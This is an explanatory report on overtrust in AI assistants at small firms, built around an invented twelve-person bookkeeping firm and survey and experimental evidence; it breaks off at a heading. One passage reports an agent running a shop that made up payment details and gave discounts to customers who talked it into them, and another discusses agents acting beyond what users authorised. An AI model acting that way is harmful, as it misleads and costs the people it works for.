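# Overtrust in workplace AI tools in small firms

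## Small firms, AI assistants and what overtrust means

Overtrust is trust in a tool beyond what its reliability for the task justifies. In offices the tool is now often an AI assistant, which is software that answers questions, drafts text or summarises documents on request. It is built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots of this kind became widely available in late 2022. Their makers have since added the ability to read a firm's files and, in some products, to send messages or change records. Small firms use these tools too, but have fewer people to oversee them. Such a firm may come to overtrust a tool, relying on it more than anyone there decided it should.

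### Small firms

Under the usual European definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME, or small firm) has fewer than 250 staff, and a micro firm has fewer than ten. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, a study of Italian software companies, Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026) cite figures that SMEs make up 99% of EU enterprises and employ about 90 million people. Earlier research they summarise found that small software firms are shorter of money, staff and technical expertise than large ones. It also found that their employees learn more from colleagues than from courses, and have more freedom to pick their own tools because there is little dedicated support. Small firms in other trades probably have even less technical expertise.

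An owner-manager typically runs the business and makes most decisions, often verbally and between other tasks. The firm has no IT department, no lawyer and nobody whose job is security, and most of its rules are known to staff but unwritten. It depends on an outside IT supplier, which sets up accounts, mail and backups for a monthly fee. The supplier may know every setting but not which files are sensitive, and the staff who know the files have never seen the settings. Small firms vary widely, and a manufacturer with 240 staff may well employ an IT manager. Informality also has advantages, since twelve people in one room can quickly settle a question that a bank would refer to a committee.

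This report uses an invented bookkeeping and payroll firm as an example, so nothing that happens to it is evidence. The firm has twelve people (the owner, seven bookkeepers, three payroll clerks and an administrator) and 150 business clients. It pays an outside supplier for IT and has no written rule about AI. Sensitive data means information whose disclosure would harm clients, staff or the firm, or breach a legal or contractual duty. The firm holds a lot of it, including salaries, bank details, tax numbers and notes on who is off sick, and most of it is about other businesses' employees.

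### Four kinds of tool

The bookkeeping firm might use any of the following.

| Tool | What it can read | What it can do | In the bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | What a person types, pastes or uploads | Answer in its own window | The administrator pastes in a curt email and asks for a kinder one |
| Assistant built into office software | Typically the document or email thread a person has open | Draft, summarise or edit in place | A bookkeeper asks for a summary of a long thread |
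| Assistant connected to the firm's data | Mailboxes, shared drives or accounts, through connectors | Search them and answer from them | A payroll clerk asks which clients still owe timesheets |
| Agent | Whatever its connectors reach | Take several steps and act in other software: send, change, delete | The agent finds overdue invoices and writes to the debtors |

A connector is a link that lets an AI tool read, and sometimes change, another system. The four kinds are less distinct than the table suggests, since one product may offer several of them under a single name, and an update or a changed setting can turn one into another. Terms also vary between sources. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "advanced AI assistant" for a tool that plans and carries out sequences of actions for its user, which is an agent by the table's definition.

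*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on smaller companies, describes six levels of autonomy, meaning how much a tool does between one point of human involvement and the next. The paper has no field data of its own. Level 0 is no AI. At level 1 the tool answers questions, summarises or drafts, and at level 2 it prepares decisions. At level 3 an agent uses other software but needs a person's approval. At level 4 it handles standard cases alone and passes on the exceptions. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Koch and Wellbrock advise most small companies not to start with.

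The ladder is useful, but it leaves out how much a tool can read, so a firm can stay at a low level and still have a great deal to lose. A connected assistant that can read the files of all 150 clients but only answers questions is at level 1, the same level as a chatbot that has seen one email.

A person using a chatbot or an assistant can, at least in principle, read its text before it reaches the outside world, but an agent may act before anyone has looked. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent ran a small shop for a month, made up payment details, priced goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who talked it into them. Current agents may well do better, but a pricing mistake that takes a minute to fix in a draft loses the firm money once an agent has acted on it.

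### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Trust is the belief that a tool will do a task well enough and without harm. Reliance is acting on what the tool produced, or letting the tool act. A worker can have one without the other. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a worker who thinks an agent is highly accurate but keeps the task anyway, because the stakes are high or the work matters to her. Reliance without trust is probably more common in a busy office. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a tool. A payroll clerk working late on the day before payday may use a figure she only half believes, and since she already doubts it, telling her to be more sceptical will not help much.

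Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine, since trust involves expectations about another's motives and commitments, and a machine has neither. Gabriel and colleagues discuss this objection but still use the word "trust", partly because people use it this way in everyday speech and partly because people often trust a tool through their trust in those who built and tested it. Small firms seem likely to trust AI assistants in this way. A firm that has used the same software company for its mail for ten years will probably extend some goodwill to the assistant that appears in the mail program, although the company's good record with mail is weak evidence that the assistant does arithmetic correctly.

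Whether trust is excessive depends on the task. Suppose the administrator asks a chatbot to reword a stiff letter about late timesheets. She knows what the letter should say and can check the new version in half a minute, so her trust is well placed. An hour later she asks the same chatbot how much tax to withhold from a client's employee who started mid-year and has just had a backdated pay rise. The reply sounds just as confident. If she trusts it as much as she trusted the letter, and the tool is less reliable at tax than at letters, she overtrusts it. This example is hypothetical; how well a given product handles payroll tax depends on the country and the version, and has to be tested.

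In a hypothetical case, the administrator believes the tool gets 99 out of 100 tax questions right, but it gets 95 right, so there are five errors where she expects one. Five clumsy phrases in a hundred letters might do no harm, but five errors in a hundred payslips mean that five people are paid the wrong amount.

Gabriel and colleagues think overtrust is especially troublesome when users lack expertise in a task, such as managing their finances, because they cannot easily challenge the answer. But expertise is separate from overtrust. A clerk with twenty years in payroll can overtrust the tool as much as the administrator does, though she is more likely to notice when a figure looks odd.

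Undertrust is trust lower than the tool's reliability justifies. A bookkeeper who still retypes every bank statement by hand because a chatbot misled them in 2023 may be wasting hours. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that relying too little on AI can do as much harm as relying too much, and that researchers have studied it less. Underestimating a tool can also be unsafe. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people who know an older version may not realize that an update has added abilities, such as starting a payment. Someone who thinks the assistant can only draft messages will take no precautions against it sending them.

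Researchers often measure how people act on a tool's advice rather than how much they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Under these definitions, a person relies appropriately only if she can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference. A long run of success is therefore weak evidence that the person checking can spot errors. If an owner approves 200 drafts in a row and all are correct, nobody knows whether he would have caught a mistake in the next one. He may have slipped into automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has usually been right. Human review requires a person who can spot errors and stop them before an output or action takes effect.

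A questionnaire about the owner's trust would not show whether the owner overtrusts an AI tool. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that a high or low trust score alone cannot show good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence of performance and whether the user's action suits the risk. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* notes that most of this research has studied people who receive advice from an AI but make the decision themselves. An AI agent may act without first offering advice that the user could reject.

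### Explicit decisions, and arrangements without one

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who knew ChatGPT but were new to agents, separates how well a tool does a job from whether anyone agreed to give it that job. It examines whether complaints come from errors in the output or from an agent doing more than its user thought she had authorised. Permissions are what software technically lets a tool reach or do, while authorisation is what the firm has decided the tool may do, which can be narrower.

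*Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes a decision as a conscious weighing of options against a goal. It uses three phases from Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of decisions in organisations: noticing a problem and gathering facts, working out criteria and alternatives, and choosing. In a firm, an explicit decision must also be made by someone entitled to make it, state the tool, data and action it covers, and be recorded where others can find it later. A short note is enough if the owner puts it where the staff look, for example: "The assistant in our mail program may draft replies to clients. It may not open the payroll folder. One of us reads every draft before it goes."

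An arrangement can also arise from a default setting. Suppose a firm's office software arrives with an assistant that is already active and able to read the mailbox. The software company chose this setting. Nobody in the firm reached even Simon's first phase, because nobody noticed that there was anything to decide.

Overtrust can also grow from a precedent. A bookkeeper uploads a client's ledger to find out why it does not balance, mentions it over lunch, and no one objects. A month later three colleagues do the same, and a newcomer learns it as standard practice. Everyone knows about it and takes the silence for approval, but no one has considered another method or asked what the client would say.

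A private habit is harder to see. A payroll clerk who checks her sums with her own chatbot account, on her own phone, may have thought carefully about it, but she had no authority to decide it for the firm, and nobody else could find the decision afterwards. This is shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the firm's approval or knowledge. An owner who wanted to work out how the firm had been using AI could look up the default in a settings menu and ask around about the precedent, but he would have to rely on the clerk to tell him about the private habit.

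General permission to experiment with AI is a borderline case. Apuliasoft, a software firm in Bari with 45 staff, had no AI policy when Calefato and colleagues began studying it. Management had deliberately let developers choose whether to use AI, which tools to use, and how. Management was entitled to do this, but the permission did not specify any tools, data or actions, so it gave developers no guidance on whether they could paste in a client's code. Six of the twelve developers interviewed raised worries about privacy and confidentiality.

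### From rewording emails to chasing invoices

In the invented firm, the administrator starts rewording emails in a public chatbot in spring. Over the summer the bookkeepers begin using the assistant in their office software, and one of them attaches a client's ledger. Staff are constantly looking for files, so the owner asks the IT supplier whether the assistant could search the shared drive, and the supplier connects all of it, including payroll. By winter the assistant is drafting reminders to customers who have not paid the clients' invoices. The owner reads each one for some weeks, finds nothing wrong, and switches on automatic sending for small sums. Later he raises the limit. Eighteen months after the first reworded email, an agent reads the ledgers and the mailbox and writes to strangers in the firm's name. Each step took a few minutes and had a sensible reason, but nobody decided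 whether the firm should have such an agent.

This path as a whole is a hypothesis. The evidence for it covers the separate parts, and much of that evidence comes from other settings. TechRadar's *The risk for SMBs is not reckless use of AI* quotes a similar view from Zilvinas Girenas, head of product at the software vendor Nexos.ai, who sees the danger for smaller businesses in "invisible workflow change". He was writing about legal work and his company has a commercial interest, so his remark is weak evidence.

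A brief search of preprints and the open web found no study that followed a small firm along the whole path. The closest is a study of Apuliasoft, whose developers Calefato and colleagues surveyed in summer 2024 and again in February 2025. Between the surveys, they interviewed twelve developers and went through chat histories in eleven sessions. In the first survey, 68% of those who used AI at work thought it could encourage better development practices. In the second, 71% saw at least a slight improvement in software quality, but 18% thought quality had slightly worsened, and respondents rated the tools only moderately or somewhat reliable. Even so, 88% used them daily or several times a week. Only 27 people answered the first survey and 17 the second, and because the answers were anonymous, nobody can tell whether any individual's opinion changed.

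These results do not fit well with the idea that trust simply rises with use. Use stayed high while opinions grew more mixed, and many of the developers said they double-checked the AI's output. A larger survey by the same team, of 154 developers in Italian SMEs, found that the intention to keep using AI was associated with perceived productivity, enjoyment and ease of use, while organisational support made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the idea that people keep using AI for their own reasons, regardless of their firm's support.

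It is doubtful how far these findings apply to bookkeepers. Developers can run code to see whether it fails, but there is no similar test for a tactful email. The developers were also mostly using chatbots. The study began after staff had started using AI, and it did not track what data the tools could access. Apuliasoft also made deliberate decisions about AI use. About a year after the first survey, its management reported that it had adopted one assistant company-wide, with use still voluntary, and was developing an AI policy.

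Payment records cover far more firms but show much less about each one. The JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* draws on 4.6 million firms operating between 2019 and 2025. It counts a firm as a user once it pays for an AI service, so it misses firms that use only free chatbots. The institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* (2026), which sums up the series, reports that small businesses have kept paying and now use a broader range of services. Bank records would show this pattern if firms were on the early part of the path to overtrust, but also if they had chosen several tools carefully.

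## How AI tools enter a firm without a decision to adopt them

A large firm that wants new software usually has to pay for it, check its security and sign a contract, so a budget holder, a security team or a lawyer can refuse it. These steps long predate chatbots, but they still make it harder for an AI tool to enter the firm without anyone choosing it. In the invented bookkeeping firm, only the owner can refuse. He can turn down a purchase or a contract if somebody brings him one, but an AI tool may be free, come with software he has paid for since 2019, or be on a freelancer's laptop.

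The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asks businesses every year how they handle cyber security. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. DSIT defines a "small" business as one with 10 to 49 staff.

| Share of UK businesses that | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
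|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| formally review risks from their immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| use an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

Fewer than half of large firms formally review their suppliers, so they are less thorough than the description above suggests, but micro firms are only a quarter as likely to do so. The gap is similar when firms buy software. 69% of large businesses consider security to a large extent, compared with 22% of all businesses.

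### Staff use their own accounts

When the bookkeeping firm's administrator began rewording emails in a free chatbot, she signed up with her private email address. The IT supplier had nothing to install, and the owner never saw an invoice. She probably thought of it as much like looking up a word in an online dictionary.

Employees of a large firm can also open a free account without going through purchasing. But a large firm may have a security team that decides which websites work computers can open, and an employee who finds the chatbot blocked at least learns to ask whether it is allowed. The bookkeeping firm's supplier could block the site too, but only if someone thought of doing so.

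Even when the firm pays for an AI tool, the owner may not ask how staff use it. If a payroll clerk claims £20 a month for a chatbot on expenses, the owner will consider whether it is worth the money, but he is less likely to ask what she pastes into it.

Card payments suggest that many small firms use AI without ever having to consider its cost. In a July survey by the American bank Chase (2026), most owners said they used AI, but only about 16% of the bank's small business customers paid for an AI tool with a Chase business card that month. Some of the others may have used a personal card or another bank, and some presumably used free versions. The 16% is up from under 1% at the start of 2023.

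Ipsos surveyed American workers in May 2026 for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that half of the workers used AI at work, and about one in ten said they had been offered formal training. Some 19% said employees exploring tools on their own had mostly driven adoption at their workplace, while 11% credited guidance or direction from the organisation. Among those who used AI, 64% mainly used it for personal tasks such as drafting and summarising, and only 6% used it to automate work with minimal human involvement.

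The Ipsos result is fairly good evidence because the survey used a random sample of the population. The In Business Phoenix article *Employees Are Exploring AI Tools on Their Own* puts the sample at 1,070 people in organisations with 2 to 499 staff, so some of them worked in firms well above the European limit for an SME. The result is also weaker than the headlines about it. The answers attributing adoption mainly to staff or mainly to management add up to 30%, so most workers gave neither answer.

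### Suppliers add AI to software the firm already has

When a software company adds an assistant to the bookkeeping firm's existing plan and switches it on by default, the company notifies the firm's IT supplier, which administers the account. The supplier looks after dozens of clients and gets such notices every week. The next morning, one of the bookkeepers presses the new button that has appeared above their inboxes.

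When a software company adds AI to a product that a firm already uses, the firm makes no new purchase. Any security review would normally have taken place when the firm first chose the software. A large customer may still be able to control the change through its contract. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 British financial firms about AI. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), these firms increasingly focus on changes and model updates when they negotiate AI contracts, along with audit rights and the use of their data. Depending on its wording, a clause on changes could give the customer advance notice or a right to refuse. A twelve-person firm instead accepts the standard terms by ticking a box, and those terms usually let the software company change the product.

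Small firms may also see little reason to look closely at their software. In DSIT's survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software and that they purchased from established companies. Relying on a company's reputation is sensible for an owner who could not judge the security of a mail program himself. But it offers no protection against a new feature from a company he already uses, because the company's reputation has not changed.

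The bookkeeping firm might still be better off with this assistant than with seven private chatbot accounts, because the built-in tool falls under a contract the firm has signed and the supplier can find its settings. But the owner never compared the two options, so he never considered which clients' mail the tool should read.

It is unclear how often small firms acquire AI this way. DSIT asked about security when purchasing new software, which does not cover AI features added to software a firm already has. Adoption surveys may also undercount these cases, since an owner who has never used such a feature could truthfully say that the firm has not adopted AI.

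### The owner's own use becomes the example

The owner of the bookkeeping firm uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday, then at work to draft a difficult letter to a client. He is pleased with the letter and shows it to the office. The staff reasonably conclude that chatbots are allowed, since he is entitled to decide and plainly has no objection.

But he decided only to use this chatbot for this letter, and he knew what the letter said and which client it concerned. He never thought about a payroll clerk following his example with a spreadsheet of salaries. If a clerk did, each of them could later say in good faith that the other had chosen the tool.

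The owner of a small firm has no IT department to ask before using a new tool, and he works in the same room as everyone else, so they can see how he works. In a large firm, a finance director who wants a new tool would normally have to ask the IT department, which can insist on a security review even if he outranks everyone in it, and most staff never see him write a letter.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. An owner may have less experience with the tool than staff assume.

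Owners of small firms also have more kinds of work to try AI on. Business2Community's *Small Business Owners Are Using AI to Manage Multiple Companies, Survey Finds* describes a survey of 1,000 American owners in May 2026, in which 43% said they did their own bookkeeping and half used AI at least occasionally. Nearly three quarters of those users said it had made them more confident about tasks outside their expertise. Adobe, which sells AI design software, paid for the survey. Owners reported their own confidence, and nobody tested whether they had become better at the tasks.

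AI use may also spread between firms. In a 2024 U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, 72% of small businesses said they were likely to look to other business owners for information about AI at work, about as many as named AI experts.

All this makes it plausible, but does not show, that staff copy the owner. An owner can also set a cautious example. One small administration business told DSIT that it would want something like an accountancy qualification for AI before giving an AI product access to its spreadsheets. If the person who said this is in charge, the staff probably know without asking that they shouldn't use AI on them.

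### Contractors and IT suppliers bring tools with them

A bookkeeping firm takes on a freelancer in January, the busiest month for tax returns. She works on her own laptop, which has an AI assistant that reads whatever she opens. The owner has checked that she is good at tax returns and agreed a daily rate with her, but neither of them mentioned AI. Nobody at the firm has heard of the assistant, but by February it has read thirty clients' accounts.

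An IT supplier can introduce AI tools across a whole firm because it already holds the administrator's password. It might install a support tool that uses AI to read error reports, or connect an AI assistant to the firm's shared drive because it sets up all its clients that way. The owner may assume that the supplier checked the tool, while the supplier may assume that the owner wanted it.

A large firm would normally deal with this in the contract. It might also send the supplier a questionnaire, ask which subcontractors and software will handle its data, and require permission for changes. The bookkeeping firm has only the supplier's standard terms and, with the freelancer, a phone call. DSIT's figures suggest that such limited checking is common in small firms. Among businesses with 10 to 49 staff, 64% have an outside security provider but only 22% formally review the risks that suppliers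 pose. Large businesses depend less on outside providers and are more than twice as likely to review these risks. The figures cover security in general, so they do not show how often suppliers introduce AI.

Suppliers hold very different views of how far their responsibility extends. A large technology company that houses clients' machines told DSIT, "What they run on it is nothing to do with us." A medium-sized construction business said its IT supplier was usually the first to raise a problem. DSIT also heard of suppliers that pushed clients to test their systems and seek certification. For a firm with no security staff, a supplier like this provides the closest thing to a security review, as long as somebody has asked it to consider AI.

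### How many firms use AI, and how many have rules

AI is still less common in small firms than in large ones, according to official surveys. In DSIT's security survey, 21% of all UK businesses had adopted some AI tools by late 2025, compared with 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones. Most businesses are micro firms, so the 21% mainly reflects them. Almost half of all businesses (45%) said AI was not relevant to them.

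A second official survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), was specifically about AI. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 UK businesses between January and April 2026. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) reports that 32% used at least one AI technology, twice the previous year's share, and that 52% of larger firms did.

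International figures show a similar gap. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 20% of firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of those with 250 or more. The OECD expects the gap to persist to 2030 without targeted support. Its figures exclude firms with fewer than ten staff, so the bookkeeping firm would only just qualify.

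AI tools are more common than rules for using them. DSIT asked businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had any security practices to manage its risks. Only 24% did, while another 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to. Lack of time may be part of the explanation. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026), using data from 2024, lists time and capacity among the barriers that keep interested small firms from adopting AI. The same barriers probably keep owners from writing rules.

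The American insurer Nationwide asked owners more directly about their staff in an online survey, which the communications company Edelman ran for it in July 2026. Under30CEO reports the results.

| What owners said | Share of owners |
|---|---|
| Staff use public AI tools | about 60% |
| The firm trains staff in responsible use | 37% |
| The firm has a written AI policy | 36% |
| Staff use unauthorised AI tools, as far as the owner believes | 35% |
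| The firm has rules on what data staff may enter | 27% |
| The firm verifies AI output before acting on it | 25% |

If the percentages all refer to the same owners, at least 24% of them have no written policy even though they know their staff use public tools. The true share is higher if staff at some of the firms with a policy do not use these tools. At least a quarter of the firms with a written policy have no rule about data, which is arguably the first thing such a policy should cover.

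Under30CEO doesn't give the number of owners or the size of their firms, beyond calling the firms small and mid-market. An earlier round of the survey, Nationwide (2024), covered 400 owners of businesses with up to 50 staff and 400 owners of larger ones, with 50 to 500 staff or at least $10 million in revenue. If the 2026 sample was similar, the table probably overstates how many small firms have policies, because larger firms are more likely to write them. Nationwide also sells insurance against cyber attacks, so it has an interest in owners worrying about them.

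### Why surveys of shadow AI disagree

Estimates of AI use in small firms vary much more than the official figures suggest. In March 2026, while the government's telephone survey was still under way, the British Chambers of Commerce and the technology company Atos published a survey in which 54% of UK firms used AI. About 94% of the respondents were SMEs, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). Yotzov and colleagues put the share at 69% across their four countries. ITPro's *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption* reports the highest figure, a finding by the accounting software company Intuit that 88% of small British firms use AI regularly.

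Who takes part in the surveys explains some of this. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* criticises other surveys for leaving out the smallest organisations, using small UK samples or collecting answers only online. An owner who thinks AI has nothing to do with his roofing business is unlikely to fill in an online questionnaire about it, but he may answer a few questions by phone. DSIT picks businesses at random to reduce this bias.

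Survey sponsors also have an interest in the results. A company that sells AI features benefits if firms believe that every competitor already uses them, while an insurer gains if firms think nobody has them under control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, whose survey found little training, runs a training programme for small businesses. These interests don't make the results false, but they affect which questions sponsors ask and which answers they publicise.

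Shadow AI is harder to measure than AI use in general, because the person answering a survey may not know about it. If one person in each of ten ten-person firms secretly used a chatbot, a survey of the owners would find AI in none of the firms. A survey of the staff, answered honestly, would find that 10% of workers use it, and an inspection of every computer would find it in all ten firms.

In 2025 the government's researchers interviewed whoever was responsible for technology in each business, and DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report* acknowledges that this approach provides no insight into shadow AI. DSIT found that 21% of businesses use AI, while half of American small-business workers told Ipsos that they do. The gap is consistent with a good deal of hidden use, but it is not a measure of how much, because the surveys differ in country, date and firm size, and one counts firms while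 the other counts people.

Nationwide's figure of 35% is based on owners' guesses about what their staff do unobserved. The wording is also ambiguous, because most of the owners had no written policy, and without one it is unclear what "unauthorised" means. Two owners whose staff behave identically could give different answers if one counts every tool he hasn't approved and the other counts only tools he has banned. A better survey would separately ask the owner and staff of the same firm which tools they use and which they think are allowed, and compare the answers.

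### Are small firms worse governed than large ones?

On paper, larger firms are more likely to have policies, training and supplier reviews, and the differences are too large to be sampling error. Small firms are not steadily catching up. The share of businesses with 10 to 49 staff that had a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52% in a year, roughly back to its earlier level.

However, these measures favour firms that write things down. A twelve-person office where everyone knows never to paste payroll data into a chatbot still counts as having no policy, while a large firm counts as having one even if its staff have never opened it. DSIT gives one figure on AI security practices for all businesses, so it does not show whether large firms have done better with AI in particular.

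A firm may also have a formal step and not act on it. One medium-sized business told DSIT that, while setting up a new customer database, it had noticed that the product did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The business adopted the product anyway. The financial firms in the Bank of England's survey negotiate their AI contracts, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider.

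Rates of security breaches and attacks would be better evidence than paperwork, but they are hard to interpret. In the past year, 42% of micro businesses identified a breach or attack, compared with 69% of large ones. Large firms may attract more attacks. DSIT also suggests that smaller organisations may be worse at spotting and reporting them. If so, their lower figure partly reflects weak governance.

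## How uneventful use turns into trust

By midsummer, the administrator at the invented bookkeeping firm has asked a chatbot to reword sixty emails. She read each one before sending it and never found a mistake, so she now considers the tool reliable. People come to trust colleagues and suppliers in much the same way, and it often works. But sixty good emails are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, and that evidence mostly doesn't extend to tasks other than rewording emails.

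### What sixty good results can show

Suppose the chatbot makes a mistake in a share p of emails, and a mistake in one email does not affect the chance of a mistake in the next. The chance of n emails in a row without a mistake is then (1 − p)^n. A tool that gets one email in fifty wrong would still write sixty in a row without a mistake about 30% of the time, so a run that long does not show that the tool is free of mistakes.

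The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the tool's error rate at about 3/n after n results with no errors. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly this value, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For sixty emails the bound is 5%. If the tool made mistakes more often than that, sixty emails in a row without a mistake would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be far lower, but the administrator would need 300 emails without a mistake to bring the bound down to 1%.

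The rule assumes that she would have noticed every mistake. If she notices only a share d of them, she sees mistakes at a rate of p × d, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(nd). If she catches half, seeing none in sixty emails is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

| Results with no error noticed | Bound if she notices every error | Bound if she notices half | Bound if she notices one in five |
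|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 30% | 75% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

She can't learn d from the record. To measure it, someone would have to plant known mistakes in the drafts and count how many she caught.

Some of the mistakes the administrator misses will be discovered later. Eigner and Händler describe AI-assisted decisions as a cycle in which the AI makes a suggestion, the person decides, and the person learns from feedback on the outcome when to trust the next suggestion. In an office, this feedback often comes late and sometimes never comes. A client who receives a slightly wrong deadline may ring someone else to check. An employee may not discover until the end of the tax year that the firm withheld too little tax. Until the administrator hears about these mistakes, she counts both as successes.

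### From emails to payroll

In September the payroll clerks are busy, so the administrator asks the chatbot how much sick pay a client's part-time employee is due. It has given her sixty good results, but she has never asked it about payroll before, so the rule of three gives no upper bound on its error rate for payroll questions.

She is also worse at spotting payroll errors. She might notice nine in ten badly worded sentences but only one in five wrong sick-pay figures. In that case, even sixty payroll answers in which she noticed no error would be compatible with an error rate of 25%.

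She can reasonably carry over some trust, because a tool that can follow a muddled email will probably understand a question about sick pay. But a correct answer also depends on the current rates and the employee's working pattern, and using the chatbot to reword emails never tested whether it could handle those.

There is little evidence on whether people transfer trust in this way. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine of 45 scenarios in which an agent could take over a task. People were more willing to hand over a task if they trusted the agent and had already used AI for that task. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work. This suggests that people distinguish between tasks, which counts against the idea that trust spreads freely from one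 to another. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and the survey did not follow anyone from easy tasks to harder ones.

The Adobe-funded survey reported by Business2Community suggests the opposite. Most of the owners who used AI felt more confident about tasks outside their expertise, where they are least likely to notice a mistake. Their confidence may be justified, because a chatbot can give better answers on some subjects than they could. A better test would give some people a long run of easy successes and others none, then ask everyone the same hard question and compare how many in each group accepted a wrong answer.

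### Automation complacency

The idea that people stop checking a machine that is usually right long predates chatbots. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called relying on it too much "misuse", which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. They listed workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. When a tool that rarely fails does make a mistake, people may therefore be checking it less closely.

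Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, someone can fail to check a tool's output without holding any strong belief about the tool. The owner of the bookkeeping firm, for example, reads payment reminders between phone calls. When the phone rings, he answers it instead of reading the reminders closely, because they have always been fine.

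Small firms seem particularly exposed to this because their staff often do several jobs at once. But much of the older research studied people such as pilots, whose work differs from office work in many ways. For example, a pilot can't put off looking at the instruments the way an owner can usually leave an email until the afternoon.

Checking a tool's output also catches only some of its failures. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish wrong advice from missing advice when automation fails for the first time after a run of correct results. If the chatbot gives the wrong sick-pay figure, the administrator can see the figure and question it. But if she asks it to list unusual entries in a payroll file and it leaves one out, checking the entries it listed won't reveal the missing one.

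### Following a system more without learning when it is wrong

An experiment by Bauer, Nofer and colleagues shows how reliance can change over repeated use. They described it in a 2022 working paper, *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, and published it in 2026 as *The Dependency Dilemma*.

In October 2021 they recruited 291 people in Great Britain to play twelve online investment games of five rounds each. In every round, players chose between a bond that always paid 2 units and a stock that paid either 4 units or nothing. They saw forecasts from four fictional experts, whose reliability depended on whether the market was in a good or bad state. Players learned the right answer after each round, so they could gradually work out whom to believe. Each unit earned them two euro cents.

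During the first six games, 149 of the players also saw a forecast from a machine-learning system that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers told them how accurate it was and that it had outperformed other researchers at the task. The remaining 142 never saw its forecasts. After the sixth game the researchers withdrew the system without warning, mainly to test whether using it had kept people from developing their own skill.

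While players had the system, the rate at which they overruled it fell by 1.6 percentage points per game, or about eight points between the first game and the sixth. They showed no sign of getting better at catching its errors, which would have meant overruling its wrong forecasts more often. They seem to have overruled these less often too, by about 2 points per game, though that decline narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

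Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, report the second decline without this caveat. They use the experiment to support their "delegation drift" hypothesis that people at first consult an AI after trying to reason for themselves, then consult it earlier and earlier, until they ask it before thinking about the problem. The experiment supports only part of this, because it measured whether players followed the forecast, not when they looked at it.

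Judged by their scores, the players relied on the system too little overall. They chose correctly 71.7% of the time with its help, compared with 60.2% for players without it, but they would have scored about 85% if they had followed it every time. Following it more was therefore an improvement, even though they hadn't learned when to overrule it.

Players also had little chance of doing better than the system, because the researchers had trained it on the same four expert forecasts the players saw. A payroll clerk, by contrast, might have information the chatbot lacks, such as an employee's change of hours last month. If she stops overruling the chatbot, she may lose more than these players did.

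Early mistakes had a lasting effect. By chance, the system's first forecast was wrong for 12% of the players who had it. Those players later overruled it 25.9% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the others, although its later forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. Only about 18 people saw an early mistake, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but it suggests that trust in a tool depends partly on luck. If the administrator's first email had contained a blunder, she might have been wary for months, even if the next sixty were perfect.

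The experiment differed from work in a bookkeeping office. The system predicted "high" or "low" and didn't write any text. The players were 26 years old on average and had only a few euros at stake. They found out immediately whether each forecast was right. Office workers get much less feedback, which probably makes it even harder for them to learn when to overrule a tool.

### Trust in chatbots can be high from the start

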